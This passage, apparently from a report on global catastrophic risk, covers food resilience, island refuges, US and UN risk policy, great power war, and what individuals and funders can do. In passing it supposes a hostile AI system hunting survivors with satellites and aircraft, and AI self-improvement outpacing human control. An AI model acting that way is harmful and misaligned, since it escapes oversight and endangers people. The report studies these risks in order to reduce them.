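A different plan is needed if industry fails while the sun keeps shining, for example after a solar storm or cyberattack that destroys power grids. Farmers would run out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated in 2024 that yields of the main crops would then fall by 35–48%. Factories that make food from gas or wood would be useless without electricity. Food reserves, spare seed and knowledge of how to farm without machines would help after a loss of either sunlight or industry.

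### Why trade matters as much as production

ALLFED's *Resilient food solutions* warns that losing just 5% of the world's calories could cause massive famines if nobody has prepared. The world could easily cover such a loss, because about a third of all crop calories go to livestock, which return only about an eighth of them as food. But if prices rise too high, the poorest people can starve long before food runs out.

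Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2008, when the price of rice roughly tripled within months despite good harvests. The price rose because exporters such as India and Vietnam restricted sales and importers rushed to buy. Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments' attempts to protect their own consumers caused 45% of the rise in rice prices between 2006 and 2008. The price began to fall soon after Japan indicated that it might sell rice from its reserves, before it had shipped any.

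A government that bans food exports protects its own voters but raises world prices for everyone else. An agreement to keep food moving would be hard to enforce after a nuclear war, but exporters have a selfish reason to want one, since many depend on imported fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. Negotiating it beforehand would cost very little, as would deciding which crops to divert from animal feed and who would ration them. ALLFED wants governments to write such decisions into their disaster plans.

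### Refuges and islands

A refuge protects a group of people well enough for them to survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) says a refuge should be isolated and self-sufficient and, for the best protection, should not depend on conditions at the Earth's surface. Underground bunkers can be independent of the surface, but growing food and disposing of waste in them is difficult. A bunker would also hold few people. Under the definition used in the 2022 forecasting tournament, humanity would count as extinct if the only survivors were 1,000 people underground.

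Whole islands could serve as refuges for millions of people. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) compared 20 island states, each with over 250,000 people and no land border, on nine measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand, with Iceland third and the rest far behind. COVID-19 soon provided a partial test, and in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Boyd and Wilson find that islands did relatively well. Their governments had time to close the borders because the first known outbreak was far away. A pathogen that spread undetected for months might arrive before governments knew to close them.

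Boyd and Wilson then asked which islands could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter. *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption* singles out Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. New Zealand exports far more food than it eats, so it could lose most of its harvest and still avoid famine. But it closed its only oil refinery in 2022, and it makes few of the spare parts its machines need. Without trade, tractors and lorries would stop, and the food might rot on farms while people in cities went hungry.

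Islands have other weaknesses. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Turchin and Green) mentions tsunamis and diseases carried by birds. Australia hosts American military facilities, which could make it a nuclear target. No island is remote enough to hide people from a hostile AI system with access to satellites and aircraft.

Preparing an island would also save fewer people than live there, because some New Zealanders would probably survive a nuclear winter without any plan. Preparation would mainly improve the chance that survivors kept electricity, hospitals and a working government, and so could help others recover. A reserve of diesel for farms, a way to make fuel from local crops and a stock of critical spare parts would provide most of that benefit, and all three would also be useful after an earthquake.

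### What national risk registers miss

A national risk register is a government's list of the disasters it plans for, scored by likelihood and impact. It's useful because each entry normally has a department responsible for it, whereas a threat that isn't on the list may have no one responsible for it.

Risk registers understate rare, extreme disasters even when they include them. Britain's 2023 register puts every disaster with more than 1,000 deaths in its top impact band and every likelihood below 0.2% in its bottom likelihood band. Suppose one disaster has a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million. Both get the top score for impact, and the first scores much higher for likelihood, even though the second would kill 50 times as many people on average (10,000 compared with 200). Adding higher impact bands would correct this at almost no cost.

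The United States may create a larger blind spot. In 2025 the White House ordered officials to produce the country's first National Risk Register within 240 days. Its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, still describes the register as not yet implemented. The strategy also abandons "all-hazards" planning, which prepares one set of general abilities for any emergency, and calls for risk assessments that exclude "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Setting priorities is sensible, since no government can prepare for everything, but officials could easily use that wording to leave out nuclear winter and engineered pandemics, which are extreme and, so far, speculative.

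### What came of the 2022 Act

Congress had already ordered an assessment of these threats in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 with support from both parties. The Act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to report within a year, and then every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, the reports are to include experts' estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years.

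The Act also requires a plan for meeting Americans' basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that power, water, communications and hospitals are down, that state governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are busy elsewhere. These assumptions are unusually realistic for an extreme disaster, because ordinary emergency plans rely on outside help. FEMA must then test the plan in an exercise and report the results to Congress.

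*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It concludes that the overall risk has been rising and will probably keep rising for a decade. Human activity accounts for the increase, while the risk from asteroids and volcanoes is steady or falling. The assessment came out about ten months late, at the end of October 2024, going by the date in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024).

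Congress wanted probabilities, but Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on them. The figures they give are most precise for the least worrying threats. They put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 1 in 15,000 a year, whereas the estimates they cite for a nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80%. They call the likelihood deeply uncertain for AI. They are honest about the uncertainty, but a range as wide as the one for nuclear war cannot help anyone set a budget.

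They recommend more research, more international cooperation and plans for those threats where the evidence is adequate. That last condition could mean that planning for AI comes last. Their table of countermeasures lists response and recovery for AI as "not applicable", because nobody knows what form a disaster would take. Mengesha criticises AI companies for neglecting what to do after prevention fails, and that criticism applies here too. The Act's plan offers another approach, starting from what has stopped working without specifying the cause.

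Neither that plan nor the exercise appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have completed them. The Act gave the department no new powers beyond coordination. An earlier version, described in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, would have set up a committee of agencies to do the work. FEMA's future is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026) reports that President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form on the fourth day of his second term.

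OECD's *Country case study United States* finds no reliable process in American homeland security that connects findings about new risks to plans and spending. One remedy is to make a named minister or official accountable for the result. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would create a federal Chief Resilience Officer, with working groups of staff on loan from other agencies. But creating a post achieves little by itself. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, and by mid-2025 it had almost no staff. An official with a protected budget and a duty to report to Congress every year would be harder to ignore.

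### Preventing war between great powers

War between great powers is the risk factor that touches the most other threats. Clare (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, separates three routes to catastrophe:

- Hostility without war can stop rivals from cooperating, or push them to race for dangerous technologies.
- A war can cause the catastrophe directly, most obviously with nuclear weapons.
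- A war can coincide with another disaster, such as a pandemic, and make it much worse.

Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies* adds that competition makes governments secretive and suspicious of their rivals, which makes each of these routes more dangerous.

The importance of a risk factor depends on how likely it is and how much difference it makes:

P(catastrophe) = P(war) × P(catastrophe if war) + P(no war) × P(catastrophe if no war)

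For example, the nuclear experts in the 2024 survey gave median estimates of 5% for a nuclear catastrophe and 25% for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If an invasion doubles the risk of catastrophe to 10%, the formula gives a risk of 3.3% without one. Ruling out an invasion would therefore cut the risk by a third, more than the experts expected from any of the six policies in the survey. The true effect is probably smaller, because an invasion would also be a sign of a more aggressive Chinese government, and preventing the invasion wouldn't make that government less aggressive.

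How to prevent great power war is much less clear, and 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* considers the problem very hard to solve. It puts the chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 0.05% to 2%, but calls this a guess. Thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on the problem, so one more general expert on diplomacy adds little. 80,000 Hours thinks people who understand both international conflict and a particular technology, such as AI, can contribute more.

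Experts also disagree about whether more weapons for Taiwan would deter an invasion or provoke one. Even successful deterrence may leave the first of Clare's routes open, because two countries can avoid war for decades while racing to build dangerous AI systems. Hotlines, military talks and joint work on accidents are useful whichever side is right about the weapons.

### What the United Nations has changed

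UN bodies have begun to use the language of existential risk. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* argues that biotechnology and AI are making the worst case more likely, and that existential risk falls within the Sendai Framework, a voluntary agreement on reducing disasters that runs from 2015 to 2030. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a small advocacy group, says its co-head raised the subject at a UN disaster conference in May 2022, and that it wrote the study a few months later at the UN's request. That is impressive influence for a small group, although what it produced was a report.

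In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, in which member states acknowledged "rising catastrophic and existential risks" and asked the secretary-general to prepare procedures for bringing governments together in a global emergency. In August 2025 the Assembly followed up on the pact's annex on digital technology by creating a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The UN's Global Risk Report warns that the world is not sufficiently prepared and lists new pandemics, biological risks and AI among its vulnerabilities.

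None of this requires a government to store food, screen DNA or restrain an AI developer. The next real opportunity to change that is the successor to the Sendai Framework. Boyd and Wilson propose wording that would require countries to take preventive measures against global catastrophic and existential threats. Even a voluntary commitment to include such threats in national risk registers would give officials a reason to start working on them.

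### Does resilience invite risk-taking?

People who feel protected may take more risks. The White House, for example, argues that federal disaster relief has rewarded states for failing to prepare. A similar worry came up in nuclear policy in the early 1980s, when T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, claimed that most Americans could survive a nuclear war by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth. Critics were appalled because a government that believed him might be more willing to fight such a war.

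Food plans and refuges would have to make a global catastrophe much more likely to cancel out their benefit. If they halved the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone, leaders would have to become twice as likely to cause one before the risk of extinction returned to its old level. The margin is narrower for catastrophes that some people would survive. A plan that saved 30% of the victims would do more harm than good if it made such a catastrophe over 43% more likely.

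Evidence from everyday life suggests that when people are better protected, any extra risks they take usually cancel only part of the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws saved lives and did not make people drive noticeably more dangerously. This evidence may not apply to leaders weighing a nuclear strike, but even with perfect food supplies they would still expect to lose their cities and probably their lives.

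The objection is more serious when a measure protects only the people who decide whether to go to war. A luxurious bunker for a president and his generals could make war seem more bearable to them, and a large shelter programme in one country could look to its rival like preparation for a first strike. Public food plans, shared crop research, and refuges in countries without nuclear weapons avoid both problems.

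## What can one person do?

One person among eight billion has good reason to feel powerless about existential risk. Some people don't feel this way because they think the danger is negligible. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, over 30% of Americans put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 in 10 million. Others take the danger seriously but do nothing because they can't see how their actions would matter.

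Aunger (2024), in *An Individual Decision-Making Model for Taking Climate-Friendly Action*, tries to reduce this paralysis by sorting the options by how they work. People can change their own behaviour, use any control they have over an organisation, or influence others. Most people think first of changing their own behaviour, which usually has the smallest effect.

Frightening people can make them less likely to act. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) describes an experiment in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Some messages added a warning about the reader's health or food supply. The warnings made people more concerned, but 13–15% fewer of them signed a petition. In a later trial, stressing the health benefits of clean energy increased signatures.

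People who are fatalistic about AI also misread the probabilities. An estimated 10% chance of extinction still leaves a 90% chance of survival, so it makes sense to save for retirement, and the outcome is uncertain enough for people to influence it.

### Careers

For people who can choose their work, their career is usually the largest contribution they can make. A full-time career lasts about 80,000 hours (40 years of 50 forty-hour weeks), which is where the organisation 80,000 Hours got its name. An hour a month over the same 40 years adds up to only 480 hours.

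80,000 Hours compares problems by their scale, their neglectedness and how easy they are to make progress on. These criteria ignore personal fit, which is how well a particular person would do a particular job. Fit matters most in combination with replaceability:

contribution = value of the job × (own performance − runner-up's performance)

Suppose a health lawyer can choose between a job in AI policy, where she would do 3 units of good a year, and one in biosecurity, where she would do 1 unit. Plenty of people could do the AI job, and the runner-up would be 95% as good as her, so she would add 0.15 units. Few applicants for the biosecurity job know health law, and the runner-up would be only 60% as good, so she would add 0.4 units. She would therefore add more by taking the biosecurity job, even though the AI job is more important.

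Work on all four threats needs people with and without technical training:

| Threat | With technical training | Without technical training |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Alignment research, testing models, information security | Legislative staff, law, auditing, running research groups |
| Nuclear war | Warning systems, treaty verification, research on fires and crops | Diplomacy, defence policy, expertise on Russia, China or Korea |
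| Pandemics | Sequencing, vaccines, ventilation engineering | Customer checks at DNA suppliers, emergency planning, purchasing |
| Climate change | Clean steel and cement, energy storage, plant breeding | Planning, project finance, trade policy |

Few people can tell in advance which of these jobs would suit them. A short project, an evening course or a conversation with someone who does the work can help them find out, and takes little time or money compared with a degree in the wrong subject.

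Career advice of this kind mostly helps people who already have choices, and is of little use to a care worker with two children and no savings. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made a broader criticism in her 2015 review of a book by William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours. She objected that he focuses on what each individual should do and neglects how people change institutions together.

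Both criticisms are partly right. If a field recruits from a few universities in a few rich countries, its members will share the blind spots of those places, and the 2024 survey of nuclear experts included few people with direct experience inside Russia or China. But nobody needs an elite degree to install heat pumps, maintain a hospital's ventilation or organise a union branch. People in such jobs can also do more by acting together than the formula above suggests, because it treats each worker separately.

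### Donations

Donating is easier than changing jobs, but a small donor has to consider what richer donors will do. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them soon to be worth tens of millions of dollars or more, were looking for philanthropic uses for their money. A $1,000 gift to a well-known AI safety group may therefore only replace $1,000 that one of them would have given.

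Small donors have an advantage where large ones face restrictions. American private foundations cannot legally earmark grants for lobbying, and American charities cannot support political candidates. In the 2026 cycle, any individual, including a billionaire, could give a congressional candidate up to $3,500 per election in direct gifts. Groups that criticise AI companies may also prefer not to depend on money from those companies' staff.

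Political donations can buy access as well as advertising. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, summarised by Scholars Strategy Network, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters who had all given to political campaigns. It told only some offices, chosen at random, that the supporters were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew this. The experiment measured access, not votes, so it is better evidence of unfairness than of what a donation can achieve.

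### Voting

A single vote changes the result only if the election would otherwise be tied or one vote short of a tie. American presidential elections have an extra complication, because states choose the president through the Electoral College:

P(decisive vote) = P(the state is necessary for victory) × P(the state is tied, if it is necessary)

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used polls from a week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. The chance was 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) estimated chances as high as 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, and close to zero in one-sided states such as Oklahoma.

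These tiny chances can still be worth something because the result affects so many people. Suppose one candidate's policies would make human extinction less likely by 0.01 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that is 800,000 lives saved on average. A voter who is only 60% sure which candidate that is will help with a 60% chance and do equal harm with a 40% chance, so the expected benefit is a fifth as large:

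| Voter | Chance of deciding the election | Expected lives saved, if certain | Expected lives saved, if 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, 2016 | 1 in 1 million | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| New Hampshire, 2008 | 1 in 10 million | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Average American, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | 0.013 | 0.003 |

Good global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, a New Hampshire voter in 2008 who was 60% sure which candidate was better did as much good by voting as somebody giving $80 to such a charity, which is a decent use of an hour. But the 0.01 points are a guess, and candidates rarely differ so clearly on existential risk. The table also shows how much it helps to spend some time researching the candidates.

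In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a simpler rule for estimating the chance of a tie in a two-candidate election. It needs only the number of voters, n, and the underdog's chance of winning, p. The underdog can win by about n/2 different margins. If results cluster around a single most likely outcome, a tie is at least as likely as any of those margins, so its probability is at least p ÷ (n/2), or 2p/n. In a state legislative race with 20,000 voters and an underdog who has a 20% chance of winning, the probability of a tie is at least 1 in 50,000.

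As the number of voters grows, the chance that one vote is decisive therefore falls roughly in proportion, while the number of people affected rises. Ord argues in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) that voting does more good than harm roughly when electing the better candidate would benefit the average citizen more than voting burdens the voter. This holds only when the result is in doubt, so in a one-sided district the primary may be the only vote that matters.

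### Writing to legislators

In the best-known experiment on contacting legislators, political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. He randomly assigned 120 New Hampshire state legislators to receive either emails from the coalition's supporters or no emails, and published the results in 2009. The emails raised support on two critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, according to Bergan's own article in the Hoptown Chronicle, *Contacting your legislator?*

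That is a very large effect for an average of three emails per legislator. It is less surprising in New Hampshire, where each member of the lower house represents only about 3,000 people and may get little mail. The experiment was small. If the two groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of up to 18 points, so the true effect could be far below 20 points.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, repeated the test in Michigan with phone calls about a bill against school bullying. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents. Getting calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, but more calls had no further effect. Bullying had attracted little press coverage and the parties had no clear positions on it, so Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts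 can influence how legislators vote*, expects calls about famous or polarising issues to have less effect.

Expert advice from outsiders seems to influence legislators less. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four trials with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no effect on legislators' public positions. In the first trial, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed some legislators in person about bills, while a legislative staffer gave others the same information. Legislators supported 13.5% of the bills the veteran briefed them on, 26.7% of those the staffer covered and 16.3% of those neither discussed. Adjusting for differences between the bills reduced the staffer's estimated effect to 4 percentage points. Information can change legislators' minds, but they care who provides it. The veteran wasn't necessarily speaking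 as their constituent, which may be why Bergan's callers did better.

*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on a forum about effective charity, uses the two Bergan trials to estimate how many messages it takes to change the result of a vote. The median estimate is 17,000 for Michigan's legislature (90% range 6,200–130,000) and 2.2 million for Congress (810,000–17 million). If the estimate for Congress is right, one letter to Congress is more likely to decide a bill than one vote in the closest states was to decide the 2008 presidential election.

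That comparison probably overstates the value of a letter. The estimate for Congress extrapolates from state legislatures and assumes that every message counts equally, whereas the Michigan trial suggests that only the first few matter. Each congressional office was already receiving 1,000–1,500 messages a week in 2013. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* found that the volume of messages had no effect on prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones, perhaps because email has made mass campaigns so easy that legislators discount them.

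The best opportunity is therefore probably an obscure state bill that nobody has yet organised a mass campaign around. States have passed most of the American laws on advanced AI. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three of these laws called that summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

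A letter should come from a constituent, name the bill and cite evidence. In another of Bergan's studies, local officials thought less of a letter writer who disagreed with them about the minimum wage, but were more likely to accept that the writer understood the issue if the letter cited a study. Even a letter that changes no vote may have some influence. *How Constituent Contact Matters in the U.S. Congress* (The Monkey Cage, 2013), based on interviews with more than 80 House members and senior staff, found that messages shape what legislators believe their district wants.

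### Protest

Campaigners often cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Chenoweth later noted that no campaign in the data had failed after 3.5% of the population joined, but has since found exceptions.

These campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. A dictator falls when soldiers and officials stop obeying him. A protest about AI or nuclear weapons in a democracy has to persuade legislators or companies that are free to ignore it, so we can't infer much about its chances from the success rates or the 3.5% figure. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people, and many laws have passed with far fewer people protesting for them.

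Evidence from democracies is more relevant. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared American districts where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of the first large Tea Party rallies against taxes and spending, with similar districts where it stayed dry. The dry districts had larger rallies, more Republican votes in 2010, and representatives who voted more conservatively in Congress. Because the weather was a matter of luck, this is unusually good evidence that protest can influence elections and lawmaking. However, the protesters had a party ready to adopt their demands, which people worried about existential risk often lack.

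Protest can also backfire. Omar Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties by about 2%, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans.

Nonviolent disruption has had mixed results. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after, and found that those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But in 2023 Parliament passed a law with new offences aimed at such tactics. Labour promised that year to stop issuing new oil and gas licences, as the protesters wanted, but nobody can say how much the protests contributed to that decision.

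Some experimental evidence supports slower organising. 50CAN describes a randomised trial in 15 American communities, where organisers held 1,518 individual meetings over two and a half years to reduce under-age drinking. Police and alcohol sellers changed their practices, and shops became less willing to sell to young people. An arms treaty would be far harder to win, but organisers could use the same methods to get cleaner air in local schools.

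### Letters and whistleblowing at work

Employees of AI companies have more influence than most protesters because their employers would struggle to replace them. On 28 July 2026, staff from competing companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324.

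The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. They were especially worried that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone, and a neutral party has to verify that they all follow the same rules.

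Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed the idea and offered to help the government and other companies develop the tools. OpenAI paused some training in August, and in September Dario Amodei, who had signed the statement, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The White House accord and the US-China dialogue came later that month. As announced, neither included a way to verify a slowdown.

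It is hard to know how much the letter contributed. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach only a week earlier, and the breach was also a reason for its August pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach might make it necessary to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Several signatories were executives, which made the letter more prominent but less of a challenge to management. The letter did show that many people at rival companies would accept joint limits, which each company needs to know before it can agree to any.

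Employees who oppose management can win concessions, but they may have to defend them for years. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a 2026 letter in which nearly 1,000 employees urged both companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI.

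Whistleblowers take personal risks to reveal what a company wants to hide. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose their shares. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists exposed it.

Legal protection has improved since then. California's AI law bars large developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires them to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing such risks, so an engineer who finds a problem by chance may have to rely on weaker general laws. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. People who work with nuclear secrets have fewer options, since leaking classified information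 to a journalist is usually a crime even if it reveals a real danger. They normally have to report to an inspector general or an authorised committee of Congress.

These laws mostly entitle people to compensation after an employer has punished them, and getting it can take years. Anyone thinking of reporting a danger should see a lawyer before copying any documents.

### What consumption can and can't change

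Household spending has almost no effect on nuclear, biological or AI risk. Consumers do not buy nuclear weapons, and their purchases do not affect whether a terrorist orders DNA. Cancelling a $20-a-month AI subscription takes $240 a year from a company that spends billions. A boycott could matter if millions of people joined it, but most of its effect would then come from the organising.

Household choices affect emissions. Aunger lists heating and cooling, travel by car and plane, and eating meat as the three most important. Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas estimated in 2017 that living without a car saves about 2.4 tonnes of CO2 a year, avoiding one return transatlantic flight saves 1.6 tonnes, and eating a plant-based diet saves 0.8 tonnes a year. Someone who did all three every year for 40 years would prevent about 190 tonnes.

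By UNEP's rule of 0.1°C per 200 billion tonnes, that lowers the peak temperature by about one ten-billionth of a degree, which makes no practical difference to the risk of a climate catastrophe. But it still does some good. In 2021 R. Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100, if the world warmed considerably more than current policies imply. At that rate, 190 tonnes would cause about 0.04 deaths, so 23 people who changed their habits for 40 years would save roughly one life.

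Rich people can do much more. Aunger cites an estimate that the richest tenth of the world's population causes about half of all emissions. Many of them also control investments, buildings or companies. A manager who replaces the gas boilers in an office block may prevent more emissions in a year than they could at home in a lifetime.

### Preparing a household

Preparing for disaster protects a family, which is a good enough reason to do it, but it hardly changes the global risk. Two weeks of food and water, a radio, spare medicine and a few well-fitting respirators would be useful in a storm, a power cut or a pandemic. A prepared household also leaves more help for others, provided it buys its supplies before a crisis, because stockpiling once one has begun can make shortages worse.

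Knowing how to shelter from fallout could save lives in a nuclear attack. As a rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops by a factor of ten for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so the level at one hour falls to about a tenth after seven hours and a hundredth after two days. People outside the area of blast and fire should therefore get into a basement or the middle of a large building and stay there for at least the first day, unless the authorities tell them to leave.

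None of this would prevent a war, and two weeks of food would not last through a nuclear winter. A $20,000 private bunker gives one family some protection. The same money could support a campaign for public food reserves, which would protect many more people if it succeeded.

### Three worked examples

Someone with an hour a month should vote, including in primaries, and spend the remaining time writing to state legislators. Joining a group that follows bills saves many hours of research. If it takes an estimated 17,000 messages to change one vote, ten letters a year give a 1 in 1,700 chance of changing a result each year, or about 1 in 85 over two decades. The 90% range for the annual chance is 1 in 620 to 1 in 13,000. The letters should support bills that would reduce a catastrophic risk, such as compulsory DNA screening. A letter that arrives while legislators are still undecided is more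 useful than one that arrives the day before a party-line vote.

Estimates for a campaign for a nuclear communications network range from $40,000 to $1.7 million per life saved. If each dollar is equally effective, a donor who gives $1,000 a year would save between 0.0006 and 0.025 lives a year. A good malaria charity saves about 0.2 lives for the same money. The campaign looks better only if the experts are right about the risk and a typical nuclear catastrophe would kill around 100 million people instead of 10 million, or if the donor also values future generations. A donor who accepts either condition could look for a small advocacy group that large foundations can't easily fund.

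Researching such a group properly could take longer than a $1,000 gift justifies. One solution is a donor lottery, in which 100 people each contribute $1,000 and the winner decides where the $100,000 goes. Each donor still directs $1,000 on average, but only the winner has to do the research, and $100,000 is enough to justify doing it well.

A 45-year-old compliance officer at a bank, who has spent 20 years checking whether customers are who they claim to be, could do similar work at a DNA supplier. Suppliers that sell to federally funded laboratories will have to make such checks from October 2027. She would need to learn some biology, but she would already know how criminals set up front companies, which few biologists do. Before resigning, she could talk to people at several suppliers and offer to review one company's procedures.

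Suppose the new job pays less, and by staying at the bank she could give $30,000 a year to biosecurity groups. If the runner-up for the job would be 80% as good, her move adds a fifth of the job's value. The job would then have to be worth more than $150,000 a year to biosecurity for the move to do more good than the donations. If the runner-up would be only half as good, the threshold falls to $60,000. So she should ask each supplier who else has applied.

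## What can companies, universities, funders and campaign groups do?

Most of what an individual can do depends on an organisation. A donor needs a group worth funding, and a student who wants to model nuclear winter needs a department that will supervise her. The people who run these organisations make choices that individuals can't and that governments usually don't.

### Funders

A foundation can pay for work years before any government wants it, and can start or stop without anyone's vote. It can also move fast. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, describes a $10 million grant that staff approved 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the official who investigated it.

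Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, estimates this year's giving by 12 other funders as well. The estimates total about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice.

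Funding for the other threats differs greatly. Gifts for cutting emissions exceeded 2% of the world's philanthropy for the first time in 2024, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) is based on grant records from before the MacArthur Foundation left the field.

| Threat | Private giving per year | How concentrated it is |
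|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $11.7–18.4 billion (2024) | Mostly in the United States and Europe |
| AI | About $1.85 billion (2026, estimated) | 54% from Coefficient Giving |
| Pandemics | Over $150 million from Coefficient Giving alone (2026, to September) | No reliable total |
| Nuclear war | About $47 million (before MacArthur left) | About a third from MacArthur |

The pandemic figure excludes the billions that governments and older foundations spend on public health. In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Ruhl argues that disproportionately little of this money goes to the worst threats.

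Private donors spend about 40 times as much on AI as on nuclear war. Ord estimates that AI poses a hundred times as much existential risk, so on his figures nuclear work still gets more money per unit of risk. The superforecasters rate extinction from AI as only about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, so on their figures nuclear work gets about an eighth as much per unit of risk as AI work. Neither calculation measures what an additional dollar would achieve.

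Funders can also attach conditions to their money. Signatories of NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, who include the heads of CEPI and Sentinel Bio, promise to review the safety and security of biological research before and after they fund it. These reviews can cover private and foreign laboratories that American funding rules don't. But a scientist turned down by one funder can apply to another, so the compact needs many more signatories to make much difference.

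### What MacArthur's exit did to nuclear work

The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, had funded nuclear work since the 1980s and gave roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final programme of about $30 million. Its goals were a stronger and more stable nuclear order by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, a review found that grantees had helped keep governments talking, but it found no clear path to either goal.

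By that standard the programme had failed. But no foundation could have delivered such an agreement when the governments concerned didn't want one, and the review's finding about dialogue suggests the grants did some good. Russia invaded Ukraine eight months after the announcement. A funder whose targets depend on cooperation between hostile states will tend to give up when relations are worst, which is when the work is most needed.

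Toma expected a funding gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because a new programme at the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy would replace most of MacArthur's $15 million. She was still very confident that the field would suffer a massive and possibly irreversible loss of experts. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which drew on 62 interviews conducted between December 2022 and July 2024, provides some evidence on her prediction. Ten organisations at the centre of the field had received $12.8 million to help them adjust, and nearly half had found some replacement money. Most were still worried about sustaining their work. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave.

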